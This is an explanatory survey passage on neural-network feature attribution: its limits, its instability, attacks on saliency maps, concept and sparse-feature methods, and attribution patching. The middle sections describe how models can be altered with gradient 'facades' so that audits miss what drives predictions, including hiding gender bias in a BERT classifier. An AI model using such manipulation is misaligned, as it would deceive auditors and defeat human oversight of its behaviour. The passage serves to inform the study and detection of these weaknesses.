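There are also two assumptions about the setting. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range around the input that the user is asking about. The class of possible models must include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and vary freely elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

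Now suppose the user has any rule for deciding from the scores whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Let s be the lowest probability that the rule is right for a rising model, and t the lowest probability that it is right for a falling one. The theorem gives

s + t ≤ 1

A coin toss gets 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rising" gets 1 + 0. No rule based on the scores can guarantee a total above 1. The same limit applies to any other pair of local behaviours, such as "the output reacts to this feature" and "it doesn't".

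The idea behind the proof is visible in a model with one feature. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and consider

f(x) = |x − 0.5| − 0.5

This function is 0 at the baseline, falls to −0.5 halfway and returns to 0 at the input, where it is rising. Completeness requires a score of f(1) − f(0) = 0. The function −f also has a score of 0 but is falling at the input, so we can't tell from the score alone which of the two functions we have. We can also give f any score without changing its behaviour near the input. For example, lowering its output at the baseline to −7 changes the score to 7. With more features, we add a separate function for each one, and linearity ensures that the other functions don't affect this score.

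The plain gradient isn't complete, but it gives the right answers in this example, 1 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always detect whether the output reacts to small enough changes in a feature. It fails with larger changes, for the reasons given under saturation.

Switching to another method that follows similar axioms is unlikely to help, since *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit on ranking strongly correlated features.

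### How much does the theorem rule out?

The theorem concerns the worst case over a rich class of models, and attribution may be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on five sets of tabular data and three sets of small images. They changed each feature's value by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded how the output changed. They checked whether the attribution scores predicted either the direction of the change or whether the feature mattered at all.

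SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because the features were single pixels and people who use attribution maps usually look at whole regions. The theorem extends to groups of features, but these experiments don't show how often the problem occurs for groups.

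The theorem also does not rule out using the scores to answer questions about the baseline itself. In the one-feature example, the score of 0 is exactly the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. With several features, completeness guarantees only that the scores sum to this difference. Still, a user's question about how the input compares with a particular baseline is much closer to what Integrated Gradients measures than a loan applicant's question about the effect of a small raise.

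The theorem is also consistent with good results on a fixed task. If a method reliably finds planted words in a certain kind of text classifier, that is evidence about such classifiers, which are a small part of the rich class in the theorem. The evidence may not carry over to another model or another question, and completeness and linearity don't guarantee that it will.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then querying the model directly. For one feature, this can be very cheap. Suppose the output can change by at most one unit per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 within a range of 0.05. Their formula gives the probability of detecting it with n random queries as

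1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01/0.05)ⁿ

Five queries are enough for a probability of 92%, with no false alarms. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, a probability of over 90% is estimated to require roughly 20,000 queries.

An attribution map could reduce this work by helping researchers choose which features to query first, much as word scores guided the search for passages that made the injury classifier err.

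## How stable are the scores?

Consider a function that is almost a straight line:

f(x) = x + 0.01 × sin(1000x)

The sine term never changes the output by more than 0.01, but it oscillates so quickly that it dominates the derivative:

f′(x) = 1 + 10 × cos(1000x)

At x = 0 the derivative is 11. At x = 0.00314 it is −9, although the output has risen by only 0.00314. A gradient map would show x strongly raising the output at the first point and strongly lowering it at the second.

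Lyu and colleagues list this instability as a weakness. Ordinary noise in the input can cause it, and an attacker can search for it. Scores can also change when a developer retrains the network from a different random starting point (seed), or when a user applies another method to the same model and input. These problems have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Why gradients jump

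For a small input change δ, the gradient changes by approximately

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures the function's curvature. In the example, the second derivative is −10,000 at x = 0.00157. A step of 0.0001 from there lowers the derivative by about 1 and raises the output by only 0.00005. A linear function has no curvature, so its gradient never changes.

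Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, use this formula to argue that the problem is worse for inputs with many entries. In a network with a single unit, g(w · x), changing every input by ε in whichever direction raises w · x increases it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are equal in size and their squares add up to 1, that sum is 10 for 100 inputs and 388 for the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour image. The relative change in the gradient grows in proportion to this sum. In this single-unit network, every entry of the gradient changes by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The pattern of the map can change only if the network has several units with different weights.

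A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each linear region and changes abruptly at the border between regions. A large network has very many of these borders.

Depth can also make scores less stable. According to *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), gradients in plain feedforward networks increasingly resemble white noise as layers are added, but residual connections greatly reduce this effect. Transformers have residual connections in every block, so this source of instability is probably weaker in them than in older image networks such as VGG-16.

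### Attacks on image maps

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 photographs that the image network SqueezeNet classified correctly. They changed each pixel value by at most 8, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. As a control, they first raised or lowered every pixel at random. When these random changes were of size 8, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average for all three methods.

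The maps look more stable than this result suggests. Two unrelated maps of a 224 × 224 image would share only about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels, and the measure counts a highlight that moves to the neighbouring pixel as a complete mismatch. Ghorbani and colleagues note that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps.

Their deliberate attacks changed the maps much more. The software adjusted the image in 300 small steps to change the map as much as possible, then kept the version that changed it most without changing the predicted label. In one example, the attack moved the highlighted area from a trailer truck to a cloud above the truck.

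Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack, perhaps because oscillations in the gradient cancel along the path from the baseline to the input. For the one-input function with x close to 1, gradient times input can be anywhere from about −9 to 11, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives a score between about 0.99 and 1.01.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the resulting map in advance. If h is the map, g the network's output and x* the altered image, they minimised

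‖h(x*) − target map‖² + γ × ‖g(x*) − g(x)‖²

The first term moves the map toward the target, and the second keeps the output from changing. The weight γ sets the balance between them. After a few thousand steps, the map for a photograph of a dog closely resembled the map for a cat.

The attacks covered 100 images for each of six methods on VGG-16, including Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and a form of LRP that mostly uses the z⁺ rule. Every image kept its predicted label, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. Attacks on three other networks, including ResNet-18, gave comparable results, so residual connections don't prevent these attacks.

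An attacker who wants to change the scores needs the model's weights and control over the input. A hospital that feeds scans straight from its own scanner has more reason to worry about noise than about attacks. Text is also harder to alter unnoticed than images, because an attacker has to replace whole tokens and can't shift an embedding by a tiny amount.

### Models built to mislead

A company that wants to mislead an auditor can alter the model instead of the input. Suppose a model computes

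s = x₁ + 0.01 × sin(1000x₂)

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.0053, gradient times input assigns a score of about 1 to x₁ and 10 to x₂, although changing x₂ cannot change the output by more than 0.02. The sine term is a façade that has almost no effect on the predictions but dominates the gradient.

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, built this kind of façade for BERT. They trained a small transformer to give every class the same score while having large gradients at chosen tokens, such as the first word. They then merged its layers with those of a working classifier, so that the merged model's output was the sum of the two models' outputs. The table shows how often the first token had the highest attribution score in a sentiment classifier. For the last column, they also trained the working classifier to have small gradients.

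| Method | Original | Merged | Merged, small gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |

Accuracy stayed between 92.4% and 92.8% throughout. The first merged model made the same prediction as the original 99% of the time, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the change. SmoothGrad would remove the sine term in the example above, but it failed here, presumably because the misleading gradients extended beyond the range of the noise it adds to the input.

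Integrated Gradients resisted the façade well until the extra training. Its scores depend on how much the output changes between the baseline and the input, and the façade contributes little to that change. Resistance also varied by task. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the extra training raised the first token's share under Integrated Gradients to only 5.6%.

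Wang and colleagues also tried to hide gender bias. They trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians using biographies in which female surgeons and male physicians were rare. Under gradient times input, gender pronouns scored 15% above the average token. After the researchers merged the classifier with a façade that draws attention to common function words, the pronouns scored 56% below average. Under Integrated Gradients, the pronouns still scored well above average, so an auditor who used both methods would have noticed the conflict.

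Some changes to a model can still alter its Integrated Gradients scores, even if its outputs on the data stay the same. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) presents a theorem that a function fixed only on the surface the data occupy can be extended to the surrounding space with any derivatives at right angles to that surface. Suppose two input features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data. The models s = x₁ and s = 101x₁ − 100x₂ then agree on every example, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (101, −100). For an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of zero, each model's Integrated Gradients scores are equal to its gradient.

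### Retraining with another seed

Ordinary training leaves the same freedom. If two inputs are always equal in the data, one run may learn s = x₁, another s = x₂, and a third the average of the two. All three predict equally well. For an input of (1, 1), gradient times input gives (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), and each map correctly describes its own network. Implementation invariance doesn't require the maps to match, because the three functions differ whenever x₁ ≠ x₂.

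Neighbouring pixels, and words that usually occur together, come close to this situation. The attacks above don't show how much ordinary retraining changes a map, since they either keep the network fixed or alter it on purpose. A developer can measure this by training with, say, five seeds, which takes five times the compute. For a language model, repeating only the fine-tuning takes much less compute, but it doesn't test the effect of the pretraining seed.

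Suppose a classifier is trained five times, and attribution maps indicate that one of the five networks relies on a hospital's logo. The finding may be true of that network, and may matter a great deal if that network is the one in use. But it would be weak evidence that the training data generally lead to this fault.

### When the zero point moves

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, found that the scores can change even without noise or a different prediction. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and adjusted its first-layer biases to cancel the shift. The two networks have the same weights, and their outputs and gradients match for every image.

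Gradient times input can score the same pixel differently in two networks that always give the same output. For example, suppose one network receives a single pixel value and multiplies it by 3. A second network receives that value minus 1, multiplies it by 3 and adds 3. If the pixel value is 0.2, the second network receives −0.8, and both networks output 0.6. Gradient times input scores the pixel 0.6 in the first network and −2.4 in the second.

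The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed this test. Gradient times input, LRP, and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline failed. Integrated Gradients passed when the baseline was a black image, because the value of black shifts from 0 to −1 along with the other pixel values.

Kindermans and colleagues also tested Integrated Gradients with the darkest value in the data as the baseline for every pixel. This version failed when they added a checkerboard image to every input instead of shifting all pixels equally, because a single baseline value can't match a shift that varies between pixels. If the user shifts the baseline by the same pattern, the difference between baseline and input stays the same, and so do the scores. For Integrated Gradients, the test therefore exposes a poorly matched baseline more than random instability. Gradient times input has no baseline to adjust,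 so its scores depend on which input value the encoding represents as zero.

### Disagreement between methods

Two methods can also disagree on the same model and input. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between maps of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. In the earlier investment example, the gradient and gradient times input rank the two investments in opposite orders, but both are correct because the methods measure different things. For this reason, Sarpong and Commey think it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting maps is correct.

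They also conclude from the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. But the theorem limits what can be inferred from a method's scores about the model's behaviour near an input, and doesn't prove that two methods must disagree.

Disagreement is more worrying when two methods are supposed to measure the same thing, as when Integrated Gradients is run with two baselines that both represent "no information". Averaging the maps would hide the disagreement. Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible, because a single façade is less likely to distort all of their maps.

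### What smoothing costs

SmoothGrad works well on the one-input function if its noise is wide enough. The sine has a period of 0.0063, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 averages over several cycles and brings the expected derivative to 1. With noise of 0.001, the expected derivative at x = 0 is still about 7.1.

The number of samples also matters. Individual derivatives vary by about 7 around their mean, so an average of 50 has a typical error of 1, which is as large as the mean. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take 5,000 samples. Real networks may be less extreme. Dombrowski and colleagues give 10 to 50 samples as typical, and each sample needs a forward and a backward pass. More samples don't fix the underlying method. In the constant-shift test, SmoothGrad's result matched that of the method it was applied to.

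Dombrowski and colleagues propose a cheaper remedy, which is to replace each ReLU with a smooth curve, the softplus, while computing the map:

softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + exp(βz))

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as z passes zero, while the slope of a softplus with β = 1 rises only from 0.475 at z = −0.1 to 0.525 at z = 0.1. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the largest possible change in a normalised gradient map, for two nearby inputs with the same output, is proportional to β. The bound uses the distance between the inputs along the surface of equal output, which can be much longer than the straight line between them. In their tests, lowering β recovered the original maps after an attack for all six methods.

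Replacing ReLU with softplus takes only a single forward and backward pass, but the resulting map describes a slightly different network. With β = 1, a unit whose input is 0 outputs 0.69 instead of 0, and such differences can build up over many layers. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can also target the new maps, although Dombrowski and colleagues found this considerably harder. Smoothing helps less in transformers that already use smooth activation functions such as GELU, where much of the remaining curvature may come from attention and normalisation.

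Training the model to have low curvature would avoid the mismatch. A penalty on large second derivatives would remove the sine term from the one-input function and change its output by at most 0.01. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest limiting a network's non-linearity during training as a possible defence, but they did not test it. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that networks whose predictions are harder to attack have more interpretable gradient maps. However, interpretable maps are not necessarily stable, and the small input change that most alters a map can differ from the one that most alters the prediction. Retraining also takes a lot of compute, and because it produces a new model, it doesn't help someone auditing an existing one.

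### Guarantees for transformers

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tests stability on transformers, but defines it differently from earlier work. The test keeps the highest-scoring 25% of the input, masks the rest, and then restores up to r of the masked features at random. The stability rate is the proportion of these additions that leave the prediction unchanged.

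In one example, a vision transformer recognises a loggerhead turtle from only the selected patches of a photograph, but restoring three more patches changes its prediction to "coral reef".

To estimate the stability rate to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, they need

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random additions, each of which takes one forward pass. For an error of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence, that is 150 passes per input. For 0.01 with 99% confidence, it is 26,492. The number doesn't depend on the size of the input or the model, and the procedure works with any attribution method.

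Jin and colleagues also offer a check that takes less computation. If 59 sampled additions all preserve the prediction, they can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of all possible additions would change it. In an image of 196 patches, 147 are masked, so there are 148 ways to restore at most one. Up to seven of these could change the prediction without exceeding the 5% limit. The guarantee therefore covers most additions but can miss the worst one, which an attacker would look for.

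On 2,000 photographs, SHAP and LIME had higher stability rates than the gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients, and all of them did better than a random selection of patches. (LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for many masked copies of the input.) On tweets classified by RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the differences between methods were less clear. SHAP and LIME may have an advantage in this test because they choose features by running the model on masked inputs, which the test also uses.

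None of this guarantees that the scores stay the same when the input changes slightly. If noise reversed the order of the selected features but left the same 25% selected, the stability rate would be just as high.

Jin and colleagues can raise the stability rate by averaging predictions over randomly masked copies of the input, keeping each feature with probability λ. This multiplies an effect that requires two features together by λ², and one that requires three by λ³. With λ = ½, the multipliers are ¼ and ⅛, so predictions depend less on particular combinations of features. In their test, keeping at least half the features generally improved stability with little loss of accuracy, but each prediction used 32 masked copies. Estimating a stability rate from 150 samples would then take 4,800 passes.

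### Sparse features in a clinical model

In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) try to stabilise attribution maps by calculating scores for sparse autoencoder features and tracing these back to the input. The features are directions in the model's activations that often match a recognisable concept. Their model, ModernBERT, classifies text about patients to detect Alzheimer's disease.

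They also train a second network, the optimiser, to produce an explanation directly from the input. It is trained to agree with a weighted average of six attribution methods and to produce stable, sparse explanations. The table shows how much the explanation changed relative to the input for patients with Alzheimer's disease; lower values are better.

| Method | Original activations | Sparse features |
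|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 5.61 | 5.63 |
| Learned optimiser | 5.05 | 1.62 |

Moving to sparse features made little difference to the stability of the gradient method. The table shows this, and one passage in the paper is consistent with it, but another reports gains for gradient methods. Only the optimiser brought a large improvement, and its training included the same stability measures that the study uses to judge it.

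Better stability alone is also weak evidence of a better explanation, because a program that returned the same map for every patient would be perfectly stable. Agreement with the six methods makes this less likely, but it doesn't show that the optimiser's explanations are faithful. On a second group of patients, from Latin America, the optimiser with sparse features was even more stable in the two-class task, although the classifier's accuracy there was only 55%.

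Setting up the approach takes a lot of compute. It requires training a sparse autoencoder with 32 times as many features as the layer has activations, running the six methods on the training examples, and training the optimiser.

### Is the map unstable, or the model?

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that an attribution method can still be working properly when their attacks change its map. The gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, and the two maps differ because the network is fragile. In the one-input function, 11 and −9 are both correct derivatives. Someone who wants to know how the model reacts to tiny changes would be wrong to smooth them away.

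Most users care about larger changes, which they can test directly. For example, *This movie is great* and *This film is great* might receive almost the same "positive" score from the model, while *great* scores 1.5 in the first attribution map and 0.1 in the second. A user can replace *great* with *okay* in both sentences and compare the model's scores, which takes four forward passes. If the score falls by about 1.5 in the first sentence and hardly at all in the second, the model does treat the two differently. If it falls by the same amount in both, the difference between the maps doesn't reflect how the model responds to that replacement.

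Replacing words can also help expose a façade. If the map marks the first word as crucial in a hundred reviews, but replacing it hardly changes the output, the auditor has good reason to distrust the map. The replacements should be realistic, because a model can behave arbitrarily on inputs unlike its training data. If several words convey the same information, the auditor has to replace them together, since changing one at a time could make all of them look unimportant.

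## Can the methods explain higher-level features?

Gradient methods take derivatives with respect to input variables, such as the pixels of a photograph or the entries of a token's embedding, so they can score only those variables. They can't score the striped texture of a zebra, the grammatical subject of a sentence, or the fact that *she* refers to *the doctor*, because none of these is an input variable. This is Lyu and colleagues' objection stated precisely, and it applies equally to LRP, which scores the same input entries.

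An attribution map shows where in the input the network detected a relevant feature, but not what that feature was. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer et al., 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The map highlights the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe, but it can't show whether the network used their colour or their shape. Maps for other birds almost always highlight the head or upper body too. Similarly, a map for *The keys to the cabinet are* could show that *keys* raised the logit of *are*, but not that it did so because the word is plural.

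### Interactions between inputs

Some higher-level features are combinations of inputs, such as a negation and the word it negates. A single score per input can't express these combinations. For example, with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns ½ to each of the inputs a and b for both the function ab and the function ½a + ½b, although the inputs interact only in ab.

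*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) extends Integrated Gradients to pairs of inputs with a method called Integrated Hessians, which applies Integrated Gradients twice. For the product ab, the first application gives a a score of ab/2. Applying Integrated Gradients to that score gives ¼ to a and ¼ to b when a = b = 1. Repeating the procedure for b completes the table of pairwise scores.

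| Part of the output | ab | ½a + ½b |
|---|---|---|
| a alone | ¼ | ½ |
| b alone | ¼ | ½ |
| a and b together | ½ | 0 |

The last row now separates the two functions. However, for the product, the method still assigns ¼ each to a and b on their own, even though neither has any effect without the other. A 2,000-token prompt also has 1,999,000 pairs, too many to read. In a ReLU network, the second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the user first has to replace the ReLUs with a smooth function such as softplus. A high score for *not* and *good* shows that the two words interact, but it doesn't identify the interaction as negation.

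### Choosing a variable inside the network

A more direct approach is to differentiate the target score with respect to the activations of a layer inside the network. The backward pass already computes this gradient for every layer on its way to the input. If a direction in the layer's activations corresponds to stripes, the dot product of that direction with the gradient gives the rate at which the target score changes as the activations move in that direction.

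*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) finds such directions from examples. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets' activations apart at a chosen layer. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. If this vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient of the "zebra" logit at that layer is (2, −1), the derivative along the concept is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so more stripes would raise the logit.

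Their method, TCAV, repeats this for many pictures of zebras and reports the share with a positive derivative. If 80 of 100 are positive, the score is 0.8. The score describes a whole class. It ignores the size of each derivative, so 80 tiny increases and 20 large decreases still give a score of 0.8.

The classifier will find a direction for any two sets of pictures, even if the pictures within a set have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore train it about 500 times with different random pictures and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. At one layer, this test ruled out "dotted" for zebras. The concepts that passed included red for fire engines and stripes for zebras, but also "female" for aprons.

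"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested TCAV on networks trained on pictures with captions written into them. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed whether they relied on the caption or the object, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who looked at Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps instead correctly identified whether the caption or the object was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The maps' lack of concepts can't explain this failure, because the caption and the object were in different places and people only had to compare two areas of the map.

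TCAV can test only concepts that the user thinks of. The direction it uses to represent a concept may also capture something that often appears with the concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, which may reflect the suits in the example pictures more than the job itself.

### Following one channel back to the picture

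Concept relevance propagation (Achtibat et al.) uses the channels that the network has already learned, so the user doesn't need to name a concept in advance. It runs LRP back to a hidden layer, sets the relevance of every channel except the chosen one to zero, and continues to the input, producing a separate map for that channel.

In the small network from the section on relevance propagation, basic LRP gave x₂ a score of 0. If we keep only the relevance of h₁, the scores are 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. If we keep only the relevance of h₂, they are 4 for x₁ and −2 for x₂. The separate maps therefore show two opposite effects of x₂ that cancel in the ordinary map.

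To find out what a channel responds to, the method collects the pictures in which that channel received the most relevance. Earlier work used the pictures that activated the channel most strongly, but a channel can be active without affecting the output. For the flicker, the most relevant channel responded to dotted textures, and its map covered the bird's torso, whereas the ordinary map had highlighted the head.

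Achtibat and colleagues also ran a user study with two image classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a black border. Participants looked at explanations and judged whether the border had affected the prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

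People who saw Integrated Gradients maps performed close to chance but reported the highest confidence. The participants knew about the border beforehand, so the study doesn't show that concept-level explanations would help someone find a fault nobody suspects.

### Scores for sparse features

A single channel or neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders try to separate these by writing an activation vector x as a sum of many possible directions, only a few of which are active at once:

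x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + error

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is its activation and b is a constant. If g is the gradient of the target score at x, the feature's score is

fᵢ × (vᵢ · g)

Gradient times input can be applied to a higher-level feature by treating the feature's activation as the input. The product measures the feature's contribution, whereas TCAV uses only the gradient and so measures sensitivity.

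Suppose x = (5.5, 3.5), g = (2, −1) and b is zero. Two features are active, and the autoencoder reconstructs x as (5, 4), which leaves an error of (0.5, −0.5).

| Part of x | Activation | Direction · gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature with direction (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Error | – | – | 1.5 |
| Total | – | – | 7.5 |

The less active feature contributes more to the output. The error's squared length is only about 1% of that of x, but the error accounts for 20% of the total score. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the features explain the output well.

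The scores also depend on the dictionary, the set of directions the autoencoder has learned. A different autoencoder might reconstruct the same (5, 4) from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with activations of 5 and 4. The scores would then be 10 and −4. Both dictionaries fit x equally well, but only the second contains a feature with a negative score. Choosing a dictionary is therefore like choosing a baseline, except that a user can change a baseline in seconds, while a new dictionary requires training. For the clinical model described earlier, moving to sparse features did little to make gradient scores more stable.

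### Adding the features up again

*Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) uses these feature scores to improve ordinary attribution maps for vision transformers. It starts from TransMM, which weights attention by its gradient. One image patch may contain both a dog's eye and some grass, and the raw gradient mixes the two. Šula's method computes activation times gradient for every sparse feature at the patch, adds up the scores, and converts the sum into a multiplier for the attention to that patch. A typical patch has a multiplier of 1. If the multiplier's upper limit is 10, its lower limit is one tenth.

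Across chest X-rays, endoscopy images and ordinary photographs, this improved two measures of faithfulness by 10.5–34.8% and 9.7–43.0%, and the score on a pixel deletion test by 1.8–10.8%. No measure got worse on any data set, though some improvements were not statistically significant.

The sparse features probably deserve less credit for this than the dog example suggests. Adding up the scores gives

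Σᵢ fᵢ × (vᵢ · g) = (Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ) · g

which is gradient times activation for the whole reconstructed vector, apart from the constant b. In the worked example, both dictionaries give a sum of 6. It makes no difference to the multiplier whether the autoencoder found an eye and some grass or two meaningless directions, as long as the reconstruction is the same. The final map again shows only where the evidence is. A doctor who wants to know what the model found has to look at the individual scores before the method adds them.

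### Attribution patching

Researchers can check the score of an internal component, such as a neuron or an attention head, with activation patching. For example, a model processes *The teacher*, and the target score m is the log probability of *are* minus that of *is*. The experimenter replaces one activation a with the value it takes for *The teachers* and measures the change in m:

effect = m(a_patch) − m(a_clean)

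Attribution patching avoids a separate forward pass for each component by estimating all the effects together, using the first two terms of a Taylor expansion:

m(a_patch) ≈ m(a_clean) + (a_patch − a_clean) · ∇m

Subtracting m(a_clean) from both sides leaves the estimate

effect ≈ (a_patch − a_clean) · ∇m

The two forward passes provide both values of every activation, and one backward pass provides every gradient. If the patched value of a sparse feature is zero, the formula estimates the effect of removing the feature, so it gives the feature's score from the previous example with the opposite sign.

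The estimate is exact if m is linear between the two values of a, but otherwise it can miss the effect entirely. For the earlier function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), patching x from a clean value of 2 to 0 changes the output by −1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimate is 0.

Layer normalisation causes a similar failure in transformers. Suppose the target score is the first entry of the normalised vector. The vector (3, 1) becomes (1, −1), and a patched vector of (1, 3) becomes (−1, 1), so the true effect is −2. The gradient at (3, 1) is zero, as in the earlier example, so attribution patching predicts no effect. Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching, found that it did notably badly on the residual stream, the running sum that residual connections carry from layer to layer. He blamed the stream's large activations and the normalisation that follows. The method also has difficulty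 with the first feed-forward (MLP) layer of GPT-2 Small, because that layer works like an extension of the embedding.

### RelP

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in this formula with the corresponding coefficient from LRP. In the example, LRP treats the standard deviation as fixed at 1, so the score becomes half the first entry minus half the second. The estimate is ½ × (1 − 3) − ½ × (3 − 1) = −2, which is correct. The estimate can be wrong when patching changes the standard deviation. A patched vector of (2, 6) also normalises to (−1, 1), but its standard deviation is 2, so RelP estimates −3 instead of −2.

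They compared both estimates with real activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts such as *Then, Anna and Tom went to the shop. Anna gave a book to*, where the next word should be *Tom*. The patched prompt swaps the two people's roles. The table gives correlations with the true effects (AtP is attribution patching).

| Model | MLP, AtP | MLP, RelP | Attention, AtP | Attention, RelP | Residual, AtP | Residual, RelP |
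|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
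| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

The largest gain is for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the score rises from 0.006 to 0.956. RelP is better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, all except the attention output of GPT-2 Small. The gains for attention are mostly small, partly because attribution patching already works well there. RelP also used no special rule for attention in these tests.

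The main reason for caution about RelP is its correlations on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, which are between 0.55 and 0.62. That is good enough to suggest where to look but not to replace activation patching. These results don't show that larger models are harder in general, since Qwen2-7B is only one model and all the results come from one task. But anyone who uses RelP on a new model should check a sample of its estimates with activation patching.

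### Component scores without a second prompt

Both estimates need a well-matched second prompt, which is hard to write for many behaviours. Layer-wise Target Propagation doesn't need one. It starts from the vector that the model uses to compute the target token's logit and carries it backward through the layers, holding the normalisation factors and activations at their values from the forward pass. An attention head's score is the dot product of its output with the vector that reaches that output. Inside each head, the value path has a weight of ½, and the query and key paths have ¼ each. Jantsch and colleagues chose these weights as a compromise after testing several settings.

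Across all 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, the scores had a correlation of 0.80 with activation patching on the two-name task. Fourteen of the top 20 heads were the same under both methods. The rank correlation was only 0.39, but about 900 of the heads had almost no effect, so their order hardly matters.

Jantsch and colleagues also removed and restored the highest-ranked heads and neurons. On a set of factual sentences, their method had a combined score of 123.5, against 81.4 for attribution patching and 92.8 for a baseline that ranks attention heads by the size of their activations. On the name task, the baseline scored highest, with 92.9 against 86.9 for their method, although they report in the text that their method had the highest total on both. Their explanation is that restoring a small number of heads first raised the probability of the right name above 140% of its original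 value, and restoring heads that work against that name then lowered the probability.

The method scores each component instead of each input, but the problem with interactions remains. It drops second-order terms, so it may miss components that matter only in combination.

### Sparse feature circuits

A list of important features doesn't show how they work together. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) connected the features into a graph that traces a behaviour from one layer to the next. They trained sparse autoencoders for every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and treated each feature activation and each reconstruction error as a node.

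The method runs the model on the two prompts and records the activations. It then uses backward passes to estimate the effect of every node, uses a similar linear estimate for the strength of each connection, and removes nodes and connections with small effects. Attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated the effects of those in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. To correct this, the researchers averaged gradients over ten steps between the two activation values, as Integrated Gradients does. They used the model's ordinary gradients, while RelP holds some quantities constant.

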